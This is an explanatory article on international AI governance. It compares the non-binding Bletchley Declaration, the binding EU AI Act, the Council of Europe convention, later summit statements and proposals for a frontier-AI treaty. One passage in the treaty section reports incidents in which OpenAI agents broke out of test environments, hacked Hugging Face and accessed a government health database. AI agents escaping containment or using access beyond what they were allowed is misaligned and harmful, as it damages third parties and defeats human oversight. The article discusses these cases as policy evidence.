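# Binding AI treaties and non-binding declarations: the Bletchley Declaration, the EU AI Act and how they fit together

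## What makes an international commitment on AI binding

International commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are undertakings by governments, and sometimes companies, about how they will develop, use and supervise AI systems. Many recent ones concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their legal form varies widely. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which sets out shared aims but creates no legal duties. In June 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which binds companies and public authorities but is an EU law, not an international treaty. The first treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and deals with human rights, democracy and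 the rule of law.

### Treaties, signature and ratification

A treaty binds the states and international organisations that have consented to it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which entered into force in 1980, contains the general rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. A second Vienna convention, of 1986, extends the definition to agreements with international organisations such as the EU.

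The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* derives four tests from these definitions. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and the agreement must be in writing. A pact between a government and an AI company therefore cannot be a treaty, however firm its wording. A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty; the 1984 "Joint Declaration" between the United Kingdom and China on the future of Hong Kong was one.

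Signing a treaty and agreeing to be bound by it are usually separate acts, though some treaties, mostly routine agreements between two states, take effect on signature alone. Large multilateral treaties normally require ratification, the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home, often from its parliament, and pass any laws the treaty requires. During that time, the state's one duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

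A treaty also has to enter into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. From then on, each party must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27). A treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent (Article 34). A state that joins can exclude particular provisions by entering a reservation, if the treaty allows it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

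The Council of Europe's AI convention has been signed but is not yet in force, so no signatory has to carry out its terms. In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

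### Declarations and soft law

In the sense relevant to AI, a declaration is a joint statement by governments that records shared aims without creating legal duties. Governments often choose the word to signal that they do not mean to bind themselves, as the United Nations Treaty Collection notes. But the Hong Kong example shows that the word alone proves little, so lawyers look for the parties' intention in the text and its setting. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), an article by political scientists and lawyers that much later work on the subject uses, points out that significant agreements between states are presumed legally binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.

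The parties to an international commitment can state outright whether it is binding. A 1992 statement of principles on forests, for example, has "Non-Legally Binding" in its title. The Bletchley text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has no such disclaimer, so its status has to be inferred from its form. The governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". The document has no provision for signature, ratification or entry into force, and it ends with a list of the countries "represented" at the summit. When New Zealand joined almost a year later, the only formality was a line added to the page.

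If a state breaches a treaty, a state harmed by the breach can bring a legal claim, use any dispute procedure the parties have accepted, and demand reparation. A declaration creates political expectations. If a government ignores one, others can cite its commitments, criticise it in public or withhold cooperation. These consequences matter, but the other governments have no legal claim. The content of a declaration can later become binding if states come to treat it as customary law, as happened with provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, or write it into a treaty.

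Lawyers class declarations as soft law, along with principles, codes and recommendations that guide conduct without binding anyone. Most early rule-making on AI was soft law. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* describes regulators worldwide issuing mainly ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules.

### EU regulations

An EU regulation is a law that applies in every member state without national legislation to implement it. Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012) makes a regulation "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". It binds the EU's institutions, the member states, and the people and companies it covers. Individuals can rely on a regulation directly before national courts, according to EUR-Lex's explanatory page *Regulation*. Article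 288 also provides for directives, which set a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws, and for recommendations and opinions, which have no binding force.

An EU regulation rests on a treaty, because the member states gave the EU its law-making powers by treaty, but no state signs or ratifies the regulation itself. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopted the AI Act as legislation, and member states that oppose it must still comply.

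The Act also applies to companies outside Europe. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, it covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. (The Act uses "general-purpose AI model" to mean one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products.) It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. A developer in California that sells a model to European customers must therefore follow the Act, even though the United States never agreed to it. The Act places no obligations on the United States government or on foreign companies that stay out of the European market altogether.

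A treaty binds the governments that ratify it, and it normally applies to companies only through those governments' new or existing laws. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, the EU declared when it ratified the Council of Europe convention that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act.

Binding law can also change. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026, less than two years after the Act entered into force. Its stated aim was to simplify how the Act's rules take effect. The EU's legislature can amend the Act through its ordinary procedures, but under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment to a treaty does not bind an existing party that declines to accept it.

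### Obligation, precision and delegation

Sorting instruments into binding and non-binding leaves out much of what makes a rule effective. Abbott and colleagues measure how "hard" a rule is on three scales.

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule binds in law. A tenant who signs a lease owes the rent, and the landlord can go to court for it. A friend who promises to help with the move owes nothing that a court would recognise, however sincere the promise.
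- **Precision** is how exactly a rule fixes the conduct it requires. The article's own example comes from the road: "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" leaves little to argue about, while "do not drive recklessly" leaves a great deal.
- **Delegation** is the extent to which a third party has authority to interpret and apply the rule. In a league football match a referee decides what counts as a foul. In a park the players decide for themselves, and the player who committed the foul has a vote.

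The scales can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and precise but gives third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is binding, but its main commitments are so general that they do little more than urge states to act. The Montreal Protocol added exact rules two years later.

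The article predates all the AI instruments, but its criteria apply to them fairly easily. The company pledge in the table is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 companies.

| Instrument | Who has to act | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Governments | None in law | Low: shared aims, no thresholds or deadlines | None |
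| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Companies | None in law | Fairly high on procedure, low on how much risk is too much | None: each company applies its own framework |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States and the EU | High for parties, once in force | Low | Low: a conference of the parties, no court of its own |
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Companies and public authorities | High | Mixed: exact rules beside general standards | High: European Commission, national authorities, courts |

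The two middle rows show why "binding" and "strong" are different properties. The copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, describes the commitments as voluntary. Yet the companies undertook to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. If they could not keep risks below those thresholds, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Few governments have accepted anything so specific. However, each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, so the pledge specifies the steps to take but not the level of risk that is intolerable. The text also provides no legal remedy if a company drops the pledge.

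The Council of Europe convention on AI is binding, but it leaves parties much room in how they regulate private companies. It requires each party to address the risks of companies' AI activities in a manner that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. In declarations recorded in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Norway said it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures", without naming any. The same binding article allows both choices, although they could lead to very different rules for companies.

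Vague wording in an agreement is less of a problem when someone has the authority to decide what it means. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community broadly prohibited agreements between firms that distorted competition. Abbott and colleagues recount how European courts and regulators developed that language into a detailed body of law over the following decades. Most international agreements give no court or regulator this role, so the states that a rule is supposed to govern interpret it themselves. The same phrase can therefore have different force in the AI Act and in the convention. Under the Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can press its interpretation on a company, and a court can settle the dispute.

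Precision is also different from strictness. If drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour, Abbott and colleagues note, a sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them down more than an exact limit of 55. Their scales describe a rule's legal character and deliberately leave out how demanding the rule is and whether anyone obeys it. A declaration and a treaty could contain identical words. Abbott and colleagues saw a need for further research on whether the legal difference changes behaviour, at least where no third party has real authority, though they thought the care states take over wording suggests that states believe it does. They also declined to rank harder law above softer law in general, because a looser arrangement may be the only one that governments with conflicting interests will accept.

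### The competing positions

Supporters of declarations say governments should start with non-binding texts, because rival powers will sign them quickly and can revise them as the technology changes. Supporters of a binding treaty answer that the gravest risks of frontier AI cross borders, and that no state will accept burdensome limits unless its rivals are legally committed to the same ones. Those who favour binding regional law, of which the AI Act is the leading example, argue that a jurisdiction with a large market can impose enforceable duties on AI companies now, without waiting for a worldwide agreement. Many governments already pursue all of these at once, which raises the question of whether several instruments applying to the same activity protect people better than one good instrument would, or mainly repeat and weaken one another.

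## The case for non-binding declarations: Bletchley and what followed

On 1 November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text on the dangers of frontier AI. The other countries included Brazil, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. No treaty on frontier AI exists, so supporters of declarations can point out that only a non-binding text has won agreement from all these countries. Rishi Sunak's British government had convened the two-day meeting at Bletchley Park, which brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

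### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

The Bletchley Declaration defines the "frontier" of AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. It includes no technical measure, such as an amount of computing power, that would go out of date as models improve.

The governments say the danger may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system does something its makers did not want. They think these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. They are particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a more direct warning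 than most of the later declarations contain.

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments affirm that companies developing unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. The governments also "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. No company is a party to the declaration, so a company that doesn't publish its plans isn't breaking a commitment under it.

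The governments set themselves a two-part agenda. They will identify the risks they all worry about and build a shared scientific understanding of them. They will also develop "respective risk-based policies", which include better tests, more expertise inside government and more transparency from developers. They add that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal systems. They also resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and look forward to meeting again in 2024.

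The only date in the document is for that meeting. The declaration sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, does not require governments to report on their progress, and creates no body to monitor whether they follow the agenda.

Participants did discuss stricter measures at the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. One suggestion was to presume models dangerous until proven safe, either all current models or only those above certain levels of capability. Another was for governments to test models early in training. Participants also discussed standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its users, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. They left all of this to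 the next summits, in South Korea and France.

A smaller group went further on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement issued on the summit's second day, names the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The governments agreed to develop their own evaluations of frontier models, "depending on their circumstances", and the companies to support independent testing of their next models. China was not in the group. The summit's most practical result therefore came from little more than a third of the governments that had agreed the Declaration.

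### Why governments choose soft law

States often negotiate an important agreement line by line and then make it non-binding. Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law* that this would look odd in business. Companies sign non-binding letters of intent, but usually on the way to a contract, and they seldom leave an important final agreement unenforceable.

The simplest reason to choose a non-binding declaration is speed. Britain published its objectives for the Bletchley summit on 4 September 2023 and had an agreed declaration eight weeks later, which no parliament had to approve. The Council of Europe's AI convention still lacks enough ratifications to enter into force. Drafting a declaration is also faster because a badly chosen word cannot lead to a legal claim.

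Uncertainty gives governments a further reason to delay binding rules. In 2023 they did not know which abilities the next generation of models would have, or which tests would reveal the dangerous ones. A treaty written that autumn might have set limits on the wrong thing, and treaties are slow to amend. With a non-binding declaration, governments can commit to a direction and write exact rules once they have learned what the rules should cover.

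Binding law also limits a state's freedom. A serious treaty on frontier AI might oblige a government to change its laws or let outsiders inspect laboratories it regards as strategic assets, while a declaration leaves those decisions to the government. The two leading AI powers have the most to protect, and an agreement without them would leave out most frontier AI development.

Finally, general wording lets governments with different systems agree. The participants at Bletchley described their own approaches to one another, including a British white paper, the EU's AI Act (then still under negotiation), American voluntary measures and an executive order, and China's governance framework. All could accept "risk-based policies" because each could describe its existing approach in those terms. This also weakens the argument from compromise, because if every government already complies with a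 text when it agrees to it, the text may change nothing.

Defenders can answer that rivals have restrained themselves before without being legally bound. Guzman and Meyer cite SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit strategic nuclear weapons. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not try to. Reagan still said that the country would keep to the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides followed the rules for several years. The comparison with AI is limited because satellites let each superpower count much of the other's arsenal but cannot show what a data centre is training.

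#### Guzman and Meyer's four explanations

Guzman and Meyer think no single theory accounts for all soft law, and they offer four explanations that can overlap.

They consider **coordination** the least important of these. Sometimes states only need to settle on the same rule, as drivers need to settle on a side of the road. Nobody then gains by deviating, so legal force adds little and states can use whatever form of agreement is easiest to reach. Parts of AI policy resemble this, such as agreeing on a common vocabulary or format for reporting test results. Restraint in a race to build stronger models does not, because a government might well gain by letting its own companies continue while the others hold back.

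**Loss avoidance** deals with those harder cases. Under an ordinary contract, a party that breaks its promise pays the other side damages. States usually punish one another through lost reputation or retaliation. One state's loss of reputation doesn't compensate the others, and retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out. Hard (binding) law brings heavier sanctions of this kind, so it deters more violations, but each violation that still happens causes the parties a greater combined loss. States that want the best joint result should therefore choose soft law when the extra harm from punishment exceeds the benefit of extra deterrence.

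An invented example shows how the balance between soft and hard law can shift. A violation causes the parties a combined loss of 10, and the sanction adds 2 under soft law or 5 under hard law. The expected loss is the violation rate multiplied by the total loss from a violation.

| Invented case | Violation rate | Cost of a violation, including the sanction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft law | 30% | 10 + 2 = 12 | 3.6 |
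| Hard law that deters well | 20% | 10 + 5 = 15 | 3.0 |
| Hard law that deters poorly | 27% | 10 + 5 = 15 | 4.05 |

Hard law is the better choice if it cuts violations from 30% to below the break-even rate of 24% (3.6 divided by 15). A cut to 20% would therefore justify it, but a cut to 27% would not.

This result depends heavily on the size of the harm. Suppose a violation causes the parties a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, while the sanctions stay at 2 and 5. Soft law then has an expected loss of 300.6, and hard law does better if it lowers the violation rate from 30% to just 29.9%. Loss avoidance is therefore a good argument for soft law where a breach does modest damage, but a poor one for the catastrophic risks that the Bletchley governments had in mind, unless binding law would deter almost nobody.

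The calculation also assumes that the same states would join either agreement, which defenders of declarations would dispute. If China or the United States would refuse a binding text, the alternative to a non-binding agreement is no shared commitment.

In Guzman and Meyer's **delegation** theory, soft law is a way to keep rules up to date. (Abbott and colleagues use "delegation" in a different sense.) A state may break a rule to exploit partners who comply, or because it wants everyone to move to a better rule. Soft law makes both easier because its penalties are light. It is attractive when states expect the current rule to become outdated and are content to let a particular state or group of states lead the change. That flexibility is clearly valuable in AI, where technology changes quickly. But the leading state may prefer a rule that others consider worse, and the light penalties will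 also let it abandon the old one.

They call their last explanation **international common law**. States sometimes give a court or an international organisation the power to interpret a binding rule. The interpretations this body issues bind at most the parties to a dispute, but they shape what all states expect the rule to require, even those that never agreed to the interpretation. This explanation tells us little about Bletchley, because the governments there neither interpreted a binding rule nor gave anyone the authority to do so. It would matter if states adopted a treaty on frontier AI and a standing body began to publish opinions on what the treaty means.

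### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same governments that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley, adopted a Seoul Declaration. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement, which China did not join although it attended. The ministers were more specific about frontier AI than the Bletchley governments had been. They agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France. Leading AI companies also made voluntary commitments in Seoul.

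The thresholds did not appear at the AI Action Summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair. About sixty countries, including China, endorsed a statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI. It deals mainly with access to the technology, its effects on work and its energy use. On safety, the governments praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made at them.

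The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The new American administration objected to international rules for AI that might hold its companies back, and Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

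The United States and the United Kingdom returned at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, joining China and others among the close to ninety countries and international organisations that endorsed its declaration. The governments concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI: access to computing power, skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. They described secure and trustworthy AI as important, but offered voluntary initiatives and set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

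Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that intergovernmental texts on AI habitually pair its opportunities with its risks, citing the Bletchley Declaration as one example. The Paris and New Delhi statements kept the pairing but gave much more weight to the opportunities. None of these statements legally binds governments, so the United States could leave the common position in 2025 and join a different one in 2026 without breaching anything. Guzman and Meyer's delegation theory describes this kind of freedom. Whether that freedom improved the rules depends on one's view of the American position.

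### The institutes and the scientific report

While the declarations changed, three things that began at Bletchley or shortly afterwards continued.

Britain launched an AI Safety Institute at the summit, a government body whose own researchers test advanced models and study their risks. Companies at Bletchley agreed to let it test frontier models before release, which gives the government some knowledge of a model's dangers while its developer can still act on them. The United States set up an institute at about the same time, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed.

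In Seoul the smaller group of governments agreed to connect these bodies. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members compare methods and run joint tests so that results are comparable across countries. China, which agreed to the Bletchley Declaration's aim of an inclusive research network, is not a member.

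The International AI Safety Report had wider support at the start. All the countries at Bletchley, including China, welcomed the plan for it, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group. The participating countries were to have representatives on an advisory panel. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025, just before Paris, and a second in February 2026, before New Delhi. Governments had an up-to-date account of the risks before the Paris and New Delhi summits, though they agreed to little about those risks at either one.

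In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Later that year the institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. The new names reflect governments' greater interest in national security and technical standards, though the institutes continued to test advanced models.

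### The G20, the US–China channel and the Manchester Compact

Three initiatives in the autumn of 2026 took the non-binding route further, in quite different directions.

#### The G20 innovation ministers

The United States hosted ministers from the G20, a group of major economies that also includes China and the EU, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. In their statement (G20, 2026), the innovation ministers recognise AI as a source of growth and better public services, and warn that outdated or inflexible regulation can restrict innovation. They affirm that consumers will decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. The statement does not mention frontier models, loss of control or catastrophic harm.

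The ministers also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these principles, governments should apply the rules they already have for each sector where these fit, and write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot handle. When they consider regulation, they should consider the disadvantages of adopting a technology late or not at all. International cooperation should be voluntary, and members should "preserve national sovereignty" over how they govern new technologies.

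Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* describes the result as a call to refrain from rules that would hinder companies' innovation. That is a fair account of the direction, but the ministers' text is milder because it allows for risk-based rules in particular sectors. It also allows for new regulation where there is a gap, and a government could argue that frontier AI is such a gap.

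The G20 ministers used the language of a declaration. They "aim to" follow the principles on emerging technologies and say that members should apply them flexibly. The headline of IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) uses the word "pact", which might suggest a treaty. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling consensus in the G20 "no small feat".

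China's public position shows how much disagreement the wording had to cover. According to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, Chinese vice commerce minister Jiang Chenghua called for a fair and broadly agreed global system of AI governance. Jiang also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for setting the relevant standards. The agreed statement gives the United Nations no such role.

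#### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Later that month President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments then announced a channel for handling incidents involving AI and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. In a fact sheet, the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI.

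The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on 10 November, before a further Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he describes a dialogue in which the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models, and a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. In September, however, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

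Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 agreement that created that link specified the cable's route and the equipment at each end. For the U.S.-China channel, Berkowitz points out, it is unclear which incidents would justify an alert or what the alert would have to contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

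The legal form of the AI channel is also unclear, though the public evidence suggests it is a political understanding. Each government described the arrangement in its own statement, and neither mentioned a signed instrument for AI. At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding, but it concerns crisis communications between their armed forces.

That may be enough for part of its purpose. Both countries want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, so they have an interest in keeping a line open and answering it, much as in Guzman and Meyer's coordination cases. An incident that embarrasses one side or reveals a secret capability is harder, because that government then has a reason to stay silent, and nothing in the published terms would attach any consequence to silence.

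#### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed something closer to the original Bletchley agenda. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might be nearing a point at which it could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027:

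- People can make AI do what they want, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

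The Bletchley text already covered human control, openness and testing. The guardrails add quick reporting of incidents and the expectation that outsiders can check how developers manage risk. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could supply some of the precision the guardrails lack.

The Prime Minister's Office does not specify what legal form the Compact would take, and the title alone does not settle it. G20 agreements are normally political statements, so a declaration is more likely. The Compact would also need the support of the governments that had left frontier risks out of their Chapel Hill statement three months earlier.

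A declaration is quicker to negotiate than a treaty, but it may delay binding national rules if a government waits for it, a drawback that supporters tend to leave out. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home.

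### Whether wider membership makes texts vaguer

Critics of declarations argue that each new participant dilutes the text. When governments decide by consensus, any of them can strike out a sentence it dislikes, so adding a government tends to leave fewer sentences that everyone will accept. Drafters make up for this with general wording or new topics that offend nobody.

The summits fit this account fairly well. Eleven government-side participants agreed a testing plan with companies in 2023. Twenty-nine agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which names catastrophic harm but sets no tests. In Seoul, ministers from almost as many participants, but not China, undertook to work on thresholds. About sixty countries in Paris and close to ninety participants in New Delhi agreed on much less about frontier risks.

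The events of autumn 2026 don't fit well with the idea that smaller groups agree on more specific texts. The G20 is smaller than the Bletchley group, yet its ministers agreed on nothing about frontier safety, and the US–China arrangement has only two members but remains vague on almost every practical point. Evidently the priorities of the host and the most powerful participants matter as well as the number of participants. The American government also changed in January 2025, between the Seoul and Paris summits. A small group would probably write a more specific text than ninety governments can if its members were like-minded, but it might not if they included both AI superpowers.

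Broad participation is also valuable in itself. Natorski describes a field with hundreds of AI guides and frameworks, in which only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work. For many of the others, a general declaration is one of the few ways to join the discussion.

Defenders also reply, more practically, that the institutions outlast the texts, which critics miss if they compare only the wording of the declarations. Sunak's Conservative government launched the British institute in 2023. Three years later, with a different party in government, Burnham relied on the institute's advice about self-improving AI and offered its expertise to other countries. The safety report also kept appearing after the summits had turned to other subjects.

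It is less certain how much credit the Bletchley Declaration deserves. Sunak had announced the British institute before the summit opened, and each government created its own institute by a national decision that it could also reverse. The Declaration more clearly influenced the report and the network, since both depended on governments wanting to work together, and it had committed them to a shared scientific understanding. Even so, the British institute still relies on developers' cooperation to test their models. In November 2026 Burnham was asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but Britain had no dedicated AI law to use if they declined.

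## The case for a binding treaty on frontier AI

Supporters of a binding treaty see this dependence on developers' cooperation as the weakness of every voluntary arrangement. They want states to accept legal limits on the most powerful models, let inspectors check compliance, and face consequences for violations. Their argument has four steps, and critics dispute all of them.

### The argument and its objections

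#### Harm crosses borders

A model trained in one country can harm people in any other. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). A group of governments took the same view in November, when their joint statement described the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

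Two recent incidents support the case for a binding treaty. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts both incidents.

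Neither incident was a catastrophe, and neither proves that a treaty is necessary. Most frontier developers work in the United States or China, so those two governments could control the most dangerous work through their own laws. Russia's representative told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. But national laws would protect everyone else only if both governments passed them, and each has a reason to hold off.

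#### Moving first pays

A government that restrains its own developers may hand the lead to a rival. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, quote Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on what he hears from the American president: "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." Companies face a similar risk. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted an international agreement was feasible.

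An invented example shows the problem. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B each gain one point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

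Critics can reply that these numbers leave out the danger to the state that races. Winning looks less attractive to a government that believes its own laboratory might lose control of a model. If racing alone is worth only 2, neither state wants to break a mutual restraint first, and each races only if it expects the other to. The two sides then need proof of each other's restraint more than they need penalties. How strong a treaty has to be therefore depends on how dangerous governments think the technology is. Finke makes a related point about the 1960s, when fear of nuclear war led states to accept international inspections that they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or intrusive.

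#### Promises leave the incentive in place

In the original example, a promise to hold back changes nothing unless a state loses something by breaking it. Inspections and penalties can ensure that it does. A state gains one point by racing, so holding back becomes the better choice once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 1. The penalty must exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 points if they catch a tenth. Poor verification therefore requires very heavy penalties, which states may be unwilling to impose.

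Defenders of declarations would say that damage to a state's reputation already provides some of the penalty for breaking one, and that the superpowers kept to the SALT II limits for years although the treaty was never ratified. But a violation only damages a state's reputation if others find out about it. Finke assumes that the great powers would have few material reasons to comply with an AI agreement and would mainly fear damage to their reputations. A treaty of that kind might deter violations a little more than a declaration, because breaking the law looks worse than breaking a promise, but the incentives would be much the same.

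#### Binding limits, inspection and consequences

Treaty supporters conclude that states need all three. Opponents doubt that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A limit on frontier AI would delay useful models along with dangerous ones, a drawback that Finke also acknowledges.

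Strong enforcement could dangerously concentrate power. Some proposals would give one international laboratory the sole right to build the most advanced models, and Finke warns that such a project could become powerful relative to any single state. Bengio listed concentration of power among the three main threats from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A treaty that made misuse or loss of control less likely could therefore make concentration of power more likely.

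### How the proposed treaties would work

Most proposals decide which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and explains why this measure is popular. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Compute also depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can monitor it more easily than data or algorithms.

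#### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that lets development continue unless auditors find an unacceptable risk. Its trigger is a compute threshold, but they give no figure. AI safety institutes, such as the British one, would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time, and could add other measures. Ideally, the treaty would cover civilian and military models, whether built by companies or governments, with no exemption for an international laboratory.

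Above the threshold, a developer would face several kinds of audit:

- Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. They might also require a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below set levels.
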